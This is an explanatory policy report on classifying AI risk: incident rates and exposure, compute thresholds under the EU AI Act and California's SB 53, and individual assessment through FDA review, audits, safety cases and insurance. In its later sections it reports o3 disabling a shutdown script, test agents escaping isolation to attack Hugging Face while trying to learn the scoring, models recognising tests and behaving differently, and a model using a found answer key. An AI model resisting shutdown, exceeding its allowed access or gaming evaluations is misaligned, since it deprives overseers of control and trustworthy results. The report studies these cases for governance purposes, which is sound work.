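Suppose a database contains 100 serious incidents, 60 from unlisted uses and 40 from listed ones. If people used unlisted systems six billion times and listed systems 40 million times over the same period, the unlisted systems had one incident per 100 million uses and the listed systems had one per million. The listed systems would be 100 times as dangerous per use, although they caused fewer incidents. Calculating these rates requires the number of uses, which is called exposure. Waymo's crash figures are unusual because the miles driven in each city can at least be estimated.

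The same gap affects comparisons within a tier. NIST cites the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Thousands of errors would be a very high rate for 10,000 scans but a fairly low one for a billion. Recall studies have this problem too. Ren and colleagues accounted for how long each device had been on the market, but not for how many patients it had been used on. Faults are more likely to show up in a widely used device, so a recall may partly reflect how much the device is used.

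Wilding and Boffey report that British police forces made more than half a million searches of the Police National Database between 2018 and 2024. As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests resulting from those searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. A harm rate based on reported wrongful arrests would therefore be zero, but it would leave out most of the harm in question.

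Knowing how many times systems are used isn't enough to compare their rates of harm if people report some kinds of harm more often than others. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of uses, times the true rate of incidents per use, times the share of incidents that anyone records. A robotaxi crash is much more likely to be recorded than a wrongful rejection by a hiring tool. If observers record half of the incidents in one tier and one in 1,000 in another, the ratio between the two recorded rates will be off by a factor of 500.

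### The size of within-class variance

The face recognition results show that products with the same use can differ greatly in error rates, but they don't show the variance across the market. Vendors submit prototypes to NIST voluntarily, and a vendor with a poor algorithm may choose not to. NIST's results also give each algorithm equal weight, whereas a few popular products may account for most real searches. The variance among products in use could therefore be larger or smaller than the variance in NIST's results.

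In a rough calculation from recall data, sorting the 903 medical devices by whether they include hardware explains about 4% of the variance in whether a device was recalled, and sorting them by whether they appear in a safety database explains about 10%. The remaining variance doesn't measure how much true risk differs within these groups, because a recall either happens or doesn't, so most of its variance is luck, as with the car accidents that Woll studied. Separating luck from real differences would take repeated results for each system, along with data on its exposure.

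Calculating how much of the variation in harm the AI Act's tiers explain would also require a common scale for measuring it. Face recognition studies measure false matches, and medical studies count recalls. Comparing the harm from these outcomes requires deciding how bad each one is. The data can therefore show that some use categories contain products with very different error rates, but not whether harm varies more within those categories than between tiers.

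## How well compute thresholds sort models

A compute threshold sorts models by how much computation went into training them, which a developer can't change by rewriting its sales material, whereas a product's use-based tier depends largely on how the vendor describes the product. This makes computation a convenient proxy, especially for general-purpose models, which have thousands of possible uses. But lawmakers care about computation only because they expect it to indicate capability, and about capability because they expect it to indicate harm.

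### Estimating training computation

A language model contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter for each token:

Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations are for predicting the next token, and four are for working out how to correct the prediction. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, has the same estimate.

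One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. If a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and gets 40% of that speed in practice, it will reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

Both methods work on a planned model as well as a finished one, because a developer has to choose the model's size and reserve the chips before training starts. This is a large part of the appeal for lawmakers, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the state's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is and whether outsiders can verify it. Computation does well on these criteria, which are similar to the qualities an actuary would look for in a rating factor, but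 none of them concerns how closely computation follows risk.

Verification is harder when a developer publishes neither its model's size nor its hardware. For many such models, Epoch fits a curve relating benchmark scores to computation in models where both are known, then uses it to estimate how much computation would normally produce the new model's scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose computation it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

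Errors of that size matter near a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵. A regulator that relied on the scores would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold, an assignment error. Alibaba wouldn't have made that mistake because it has its own training records.

### What the lines trigger

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), all providers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks linked to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights.

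California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting any fine-tuning or other later training that the developer applies to an existing model. The law also uses revenue as a second proxy. Its most demanding duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the National Law Review.

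| Rule | Line | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; duty to address large-scale risks |
| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report; incident reports |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The duties above and the law's most demanding ones |
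| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports to the federal government; since revoked |

SB 53 targets catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill sets no particular safety standards, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but they don't have to manage them to any set standard. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

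The revenue threshold makes sense for identifying which companies can afford compliance. It is less convincing as a measure of risk, because a start-up's model could be just as dangerous as a large company's, at least when the two have similar numbers of users.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most advanced models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

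### The threshold as a screening test

Doctors use cheap screening tests to decide who needs closer examination. They judge a test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. For a compute threshold, the "disease" could be capability near the frontier, meaning close to that of the best models at the time.

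The table uses invented numbers for 300 models on a single date. A model counts as near the frontier if it scores within 10% of the best model on a broad benchmark.

| Invented example | Near the frontier | Not near the frontier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| At or below 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 | 265 | 270 |
| Total | 20 | 280 | 300 |

The threshold flags 15 of the 20 models near the frontier, a sensitivity of 75%, and leaves 265 of the other 280 unflagged, a specificity of about 95%. It sorts 280 of the 300 models correctly, but so would a rule that flagged none, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when few models are near the frontier. Despite the high specificity, half of the 30 flagged models are not near the frontier, because even a small error rate among so many ordinary models produces 15 false alarms.

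Epoch's list doesn't have the real numbers needed to fill in this table. It has no capability scores and leaves out models that are clearly below the compute threshold. Epoch also found some of the models by searching leaderboards for high scores and estimated several models' compute from those scores, so a table based on the list would partly compare capability with a measure derived from capability.

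*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, allows a rough check of sensitivity because it names eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025. Epoch's list of models at or above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP includes four of them: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 (in its Pro version), o3 and Grok-3. It omits DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 3.3, Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. At face value, the threshold had a sensitivity of 50%.

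Some of the missing four could be above 10²⁵ FLOP, since Epoch couldn't rule out 22 models beyond those it listed. QwQ-32B almost certainly isn't, because a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach that level, more than three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. The bigger problem with the 50% figure is that eight examples, one per company, aren't a representative sample. Counting only the two or three best models as the frontier would probably give a higher sensitivity.

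California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP does worse on the examples in the state's own report. Of the eight models, only Grok-3 has an Epoch estimate above it. Epoch puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about a third of the threshold and has no figure for o3 or Gemini 2.0 Pro.

### How many models are above the lines

Epoch's count of 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP dates from mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 is certainly higher. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold in the coming months.

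Even the older count was uncertain. Epoch rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and gave no figure for eight of the models. Of the 25 with figures, 12 were at or below 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fairly close to the threshold. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4 were above 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4's plausible range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ includes California's threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how quickly the number of models in the higher tier will grow. It extrapolates spending on the largest training run, the price of computing power and the length of training, then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they have been in the past.

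| Scenario | Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch counted a base model and the versions built on it as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were a single entry. A law that treated each version as a separate model could cover many more models than Epoch counted. Epoch also included only notable models whose existence was public.

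A threshold that moved with the frontier would keep the tier small. In the median scenario, only about 11 notable models released in 2030 would be trained with more than a tenth of the computation used for the largest model. But lawmakers would lose one of the main advantages of using computation, because a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered. That would depend on what its rivals were training.

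### From computation to capability to harm

For a compute threshold to sort models well by risk, compute has to predict capability, and capability has to predict harm. Even if both correlations are fairly strong, the correlation between compute and harm can be weak.

Suppose the correlation between training computation and capability is 0.8, and the correlation between capability and harm is 0.5. If computation is related to harm only through capability, the correlation between computation and harm is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Computation would then explain 0.4², or 16%, of the variance in harm between models. The other 84% would remain among models with the same training computation.

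If computation, capability and harm all follow bell curves, a threshold that flags the top 10% of models by computation would catch about 56% of the most capable tenth but only about 27% of the most harmful tenth. Flagging a tenth of models at random would catch 10% of either group, so the threshold would do much better than chance but still miss nearly three-quarters of the most harmful models.

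Nobody has measured these correlations for a representative set of models, and the assumption of a single path is doubtful. Companies that can afford a lot of computation also tend to have many users, which would strengthen the correlation with harm, but they may also spend more on safeguards, which would weaken it.

#### Capability without the computation

Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability, and Epoch's figures for DeepSeek-V2 give an idea of how much. The model was trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its benchmark scores were typical of a model trained with 4.6 × 10²⁴. Unless the benchmarks overstated its ability, DeepSeek got the same performance from less than a quarter of the usual compute. As such methods spread, models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable.

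Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a similar effect. The small model can pick up skills that took a lot of computation to develop in the stronger model. California's definition counts the computation used for a model's original training and later modifications, but doesn't mention the computation used to create another model that supplied its training data.

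Developers can also put computation into running a model instead of training it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model had to answer in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ if it could reason at length or make many attempts. For example, a model that solves a coding problem in 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the correct answer, which one can often do for code by running it.

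For this reason, Epoch couldn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training computation of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. It thinks their smaller versions, such as o4-mini, were probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari compared the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none based any duty on the computation a model uses when it runs.

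#### Harm without general capability

The second link is weaker for specialised models, which can be dangerous in one area and useless in every other. Epoch searched for biology, audio and game-playing models at 10²⁵ FLOP and found none, and it didn't think any image generator had reached that level either. AI that makes non-consensual intimate images can therefore fall below the threshold. The EU bans that use directly, so the law can still cover systems that the compute tier misses.

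*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how far large numbers of people changed their opinions after discussing political issues with chatbots. A small open model with about eight billion parameters became about as persuasive as a leading commercial one after additional training aimed at persuasion. Training a model of that size on as much text as the largest Llama 3.1 would take less than a tenth of the computation at the EU's threshold.

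However, a chatbot that is persuasive in an experiment won't necessarily cause harm. A campaign would have to reach voters with the chatbot, and the voters would have to keep talking to it. It could also persuade people of true things.

The number of users can matter more than anything about the model. In the earlier hiring example, Tool A did more total harm than the less accurate Tool B because it screened 100 times as many applications. A small model with many users could also do more harm than a large one with few. Bommasani and colleagues mention users as another possible basis for thresholds. In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies on classifying general-purpose models, including one on a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. The others covered training computation, generality, behaviour, capabilities and safety benchmarks.

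### A first filter or a poor one

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), probably the best-known critique, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed number written into law is likely to fail. As Ansari summarises the argument, more compute doesn't reliably mean more risk, and thresholds don't account for improvements that developers make after training.

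Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more limited role for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but think it is the best available way to decide which models need a closer look, because regulators can measure it early and cheaply and developers can't easily fake it. They don't think compute alone should determine which safety measures a developer has to take.

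Bommasani and colleagues take a similar position, calling thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They want lawmakers to decide first what a policy is for, then choose a threshold that fits that purpose and provide a way to replace the metric as well as the cutoff value.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Hooker's evidence counts against a rule that treats every model above the compute threshold as dangerous and every model below it as safe. It counts less against using the threshold as a filter, because a second stage, such as capability tests, can clear the models that the filter flagged needlessly.

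But a second stage can't catch the models that the filter missed. In the invented example above, suppose regulators test the 30 flagged models with a method that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. On average, the tests will flag 13.5 of the 15 models near the frontier and 1.5 of the other 15, so 90% of the models flagged twice will be near the frontier, up from 50% after the first stage. Overall sensitivity falls from 75% to 67.5% because the tests miss some models near the frontier, and even perfect tests couldn't raise it above 75% because nobody tests the five below the compute threshold.

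If compute is only a first filter, the threshold should be low enough to miss very little, and the consequences of crossing it should be light. Neither the EU's threshold nor California's fits that description especially well. The EU's is lower but carries substantial duties. California's is higher and, for developers with less revenue, mostly requires reporting.

### The dispute over the EU's line

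The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold dates from 2023 and is about half the computation that Epoch attributes to GPT-4. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP, so the threshold is roughly 1% of that amount.

Article 51 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets the Commission designate or exempt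 individual models, but the threshold sets the default classification for all others.

In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission hadn't committed to a change. Enforcement began in August, and Ansari's September paper still lists 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

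Whether the threshold is too low depends on which models it is meant to identify. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. By that standard the threshold is badly outdated, because a model trained with 1% of the leading models' computation is unlikely to match them. Raising it would improve specificity with little loss of sensitivity.

If the concern is a fixed danger, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the argument is instead for lowering the threshold over time. A model that could do this in 2024 doesn't become harmless because better models exist in 2026, though defences may have improved. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to build such a model. If that amount halved every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and the threshold would have to fall to keep covering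 models with that capability. Article 51 names algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it.

A similar argument is under way in the United States. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November to a proposed federal cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP. He argued that it would burden developers of less capable systems and favour large companies, which can more easily afford the costs.

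The companies in question aren't tiny, though fixed costs do weigh more on smaller companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These figures suggest that training a model at the proposed line cost about $10 million in 2024, and costs less now that chips are better. A $100,000 reporting duty would hardly affect a company with that budget, but a $5 million safety programme might stop the project.

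False alarms can also be worth their cost, as in the earlier example of 100 systems, especially when the harm is catastrophic. If duties cost $1 million per flagged model and prevent $1 billion of harm for each dangerous one, the tier's benefits exceed its costs when more than one flagged model in 1,000 is dangerous. Both figures are made up, and the $1 billion is harder to defend because a duty to publish a report may prevent very little harm.

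### Differences among models above the line

The models above the EU's compute threshold have little in common apart from the large amount of compute used to train them. In Epoch's 2025 list, the largest estimate of training compute was 46 times the smallest. The list included both the video generators Sora and Veo 3 and language models that can write code, although the two kinds of model can cause quite different harms.

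Language models above the threshold also behave differently from one another. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave several models a series of tasks and warned them that a script would shut them down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the script, even when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied. All three are on Epoch's list. The test was artificial and is weak evidence of how much harm each model does in ordinary use, but nobody could have predicted the difference from the models' training computation.

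A break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed another limit of sorting by model. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's internal agents carried out the attack in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be secure. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

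OpenAI's leading models are very likely above both the EU's and California's compute thresholds, which would have put them in the right tier, so the attack wasn't obviously a failure of the thresholds. But the agents attacked from inside a test, so a duty that began at release would have come too late. The same model can be fairly safe as a chatbot with filters and dangerous as hundreds of agents with hacking tools, and its training compute is the same in both cases.

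Current laws only partly cover testing inside a company. California collects summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

California may go further. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under these proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown, and a developer would need outside evidence about its model before release, because reporting its training computation wouldn't be enough.

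## What individual assessment can and cannot measure

California's proposal would rely on individual assessment, which means judging each system by evidence about it rather than by its use or training computation. Regulators, auditors, developers and insurers all do this in some form, but they use different evidence to make different decisions.

### Review before sale

The FDA reviews medical devices one at a time, but it starts with a category, the device's risk class, which largely determines its route to market and how much its manufacturer has to prove. The table shows the three main routes, as described in the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, and the standard fee for each. The fees have applied since October 2026 and come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

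| Route | What the manufacturer has to show | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | $28,653 |
| De Novo | No comparable device is on sale, but general or special controls can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness | $191,020 |
| Premarket approval | Scientific evidence reasonably assures that a device in Class III, the highest-risk class, is safe and effective for its intended use | $636,732 |

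Suppose a company has software that marks possible tumours on lung scans. The company finds an earlier product that does the same, compares the two products' purpose and technology, and sends the FDA the comparison with its test results. Reviewers can ask for more evidence before deciding whether to clear the software.

The 510(k) route, which most AI devices take, is only partly an individual assessment because the FDA checks whether a device resembles an earlier one. If the earlier device was worse than anyone realised, an equivalent new device can be just as bad.

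In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA spent about $410 million in fees on device review and another $272 million of public money on review and some related costs. Together these supported 2,048 full-time posts. The figures cover all medical devices, and there is no separate figure for AI. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September, none of which used generative AI. The agency's experience is therefore mostly with products that do one job.

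### Audits, tests and safety cases

In a third-party audit, an outside firm compares a company's practices, and sometimes its product, with a published standard. The result is a certificate or a list of failings. How much a certificate reveals depends on the standard. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, compare how four of them deal with hallucination, in which a model makes up false information:

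- ISO 42001, an international management standard, doesn't mention it, but requires companies to define and document how they verify their systems.
- NIST's risk framework recommends safeguards but is voluntary and certifies nobody.
- STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, covers it only through a general control on invalid outputs.
- AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires specific safeguards and a pass in outside tests, which auditors repeat every quarter.

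A buyer learns from an ISO 42001 certificate that the vendor has a process for checking its product, but not how often the product is wrong. Trout works for the company behind AIUC-1, which also offers insurance tied to that standard, so Trout's comparison of the two standards isn't neutral. But anyone can check the difference in the published standards.

Tests of frontier models measure either what a model can do or what it tends to do. In one capability test, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a behaviour test that gave four models the role of research assistant in an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. UK AISI reports that it found none. Developers use such results to decide whether to release a model and with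 what safeguards.

Capability is an imperfect guide to harm, so individual assessment needs tests of both capability and harmful behaviour. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, considers tests of harmful behaviour much less mature than capability tests. One survey lists 144 tests of harmful behaviour, but many cover only a narrow topic, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

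A safety case is a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author starts with a main claim, for example that a model won't help a novice make a biological weapon. The author then divides this into smaller claims, such as that the safeguards block dangerous requests and that users can't remove them, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer looks for gaps, then accepts or rejects the argument.

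The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy on chemical and biological weapons similarly calls for "a compelling argument" that a model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophe, without specifying in advance which test results would decide the question (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). This lets the company use new kinds of evidence, but it also makes the outcome depend on who is judging. Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model had passed the lower of its two thresholds.

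### Why clean tests can't rule out rare harms

Common errors are easy to measure. If a laboratory runs 10,000 applications through each of the two hiring products from the earlier example, it should see about 500 wrongful rejections from Tool B and about 10 from Tool A, a difference so large that chance would almost never reverse the order.

Rare failures are much harder. If a system fails with probability p on each run, its chance of passing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

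(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good unless n is very small.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 clean runs, a failure rate of about one in 1,000 is still plausible. At that rate, a product used a million times a day would fail 1,000 times a day. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the tester needs over 50% more runs for the same assurance.

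Even these bounds are optimistic because they assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Testers can find rare failures faster by deliberately trying to break the system (red teaming). But red teaming doesn't produce a failure rate, because nobody knows how often real users will try the same thing.

### Estimating catastrophic harm

Nobody can run enough tests to measure how likely a once-in-a-century catastrophe is, and regulators can't wait for enough of them to happen. Assessors use scenario models instead. They describe the steps that could lead to the harm, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply those probabilities.

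Anterola and colleagues use this approach to compare the safety thresholds of different AI companies. For each type of cyberattack, they calculate:

Expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Assessors estimate the harm from each type of attack with and without AI and take the difference. They then add up the differences and adjust the total for how widely the developer releases the model. For example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $100,000, for a total of $20 million. If a new model raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the total is $36 million, so the model adds $16 million. If vetting customers cuts criminals' access to a tenth, the model adds $1.6 million.

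Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to limit exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The $1 billion threshold comes from laws such as California's, which apply it to a single incident rather than a yearly total.

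The inputs are mostly the researchers' own guesses, which they openly describe as illustrative. The inputs also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from phishing and common malware, the total would fall to about $31 billion. That is still well above $1 billion, so the calculation somewhat supports restricting access. But a regulator couldn't defend the 1.5% figure against a developer's challenge.

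A model crosses the researchers' proposed minimum threshold by completing the simulated network attack at a fixed computing budget; the threshold doesn't use the dollar estimate. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets this requirement. They also put Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten attempts, below a 5% success rate, but ten failures alone can't rule out a rate of 26%.

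Anterola and colleagues couldn't produce a harm estimate for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply the stages' probabilities of success. If each stage had a 50% chance, the whole attack would have a 1.6% chance, and AI that made the planning stage certain to succeed would only double this to 3.1%. However, a stage is more likely to succeed when there are several ways to complete it. Two independent ways of getting a pathogen, each with a 30% chance, give a 51% chance that at least one works. There are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with the later physical stages, so they list the missing evidence instead of giving an estimate.

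### When assessors disagree

Competent assessors can reach different conclusions about similar systems because they apply different criteria. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model's hacking ability as "High" and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the result triggered no formal requirement. Anthropic still restricted access to the model at first, as Trout and colleagues note.

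The scores are also uncertain. UK AISI first reported three completions in ten attempts for Mythos Preview and later six in ten, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Giving models ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so an assessor with a small computing budget could pass a model that an assessor with a larger one would fail.

Underwriters' judgments may also be unreliable. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported having mature controls on autonomous AI agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only weak evidence that the underwriters are wrong.

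### Models that recognise a test

A test can also fail because the model recognises it and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell whether transcripts of conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413) or real use (333). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

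It is difficult to measure how well models recognise that they are being tested. Li and colleagues found that questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another. The answers also varied with which model had produced the real-use transcripts, which accounted for 11% of the variation although it should have made no difference. The study measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted.

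Some evidence suggests that models can recognise when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In one behaviour test, Claude Opus 4.7 stated such a suspicion in only about 9% of transcripts, so reading a model's output probably misses many cases.

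Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made it take more covert actions, and inserting such reasoning made it take fewer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though only in some cases. In a 2025 experiment described in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little effect when models said they were being tested. That study may not settle the question, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it.

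The 3/n bound assumes that a system fails as often in use as in the laboratory. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%, but in 25% of real use. They prove that no average score can reveal such a gap, however many runs it includes. To detect it, an evaluator has to compare the model's behaviour in settings that look like tests with its behaviour in settings that look like ordinary use.

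Recognizing a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 identified which web-research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

Making tests more realistic only partly prevents models from recognising them. UK AISI improved its test environment until models could no longer reliably distinguish it from real use. When asked, however, the models could still recognise tests of alignment (whether a model follows its intended goals) from the tasks themselves. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such recognition could undermine evidence from black-box tests, which examine only a model's outputs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

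This problem mainly affects general-purpose models. A program that scores CVs with a fixed formula gives a CV the same score in a laboratory as in an office, so its tester only has to check that the test CVs resemble real ones.

### How insurers assess AI products

Insurers that cover AI liability have to price their policies using this uncertain evidence. An applicant answers questions about its product, and the underwriter may also ask for an audit or tests. The underwriter then decides whether to offer cover, what to exclude, where to cap payouts and what premium to charge.

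Trout and colleagues propose a formula for the premium. It multiplies the average cost of a claim by the probability of a claim per use and the number of uses. It then adjusts the result for the system's features, its sector and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once, and divides by one minus the profit margin. For example, if claims average $20,000 and occur once in 100,000 uses, a product used 500,000 times a year has an expected annual loss of $100,000. With no adjustments and a 20% margin, the premium is $125,000.

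They want underwriters to ask:

- whether the product deals with customers or only with staff;
- whether it carries out actions or only recommends them;
- how much human oversight it has;
- how open-ended its use is;
- who manages its risks, and how much they know about AI.

These are recommendations, and there is little public evidence about which of these traits insurers price today. Insurers typically estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue. By that measure, a firm with one internal document summariser could look the same as a firm of equal size with hundreds of customer-service agents.

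Trout and colleagues illustrate why a system's details matter with two voice agents that give customers financial advice. Only one has strong output filters and suitable human oversight. Suppose the underlying model gives harmful advice in one call in 1,000, and the safeguards stop 95% of it. Over a million calls, the unprotected agent gives harmful advice 1,000 times and the protected one 50 times. A use-based tier would treat the two agents alike, and so would a compute threshold if they ran on the same model. The 95% is invented, but when researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from real models of similar capability, the results varied dramatically, apparently because the safeguards differed.

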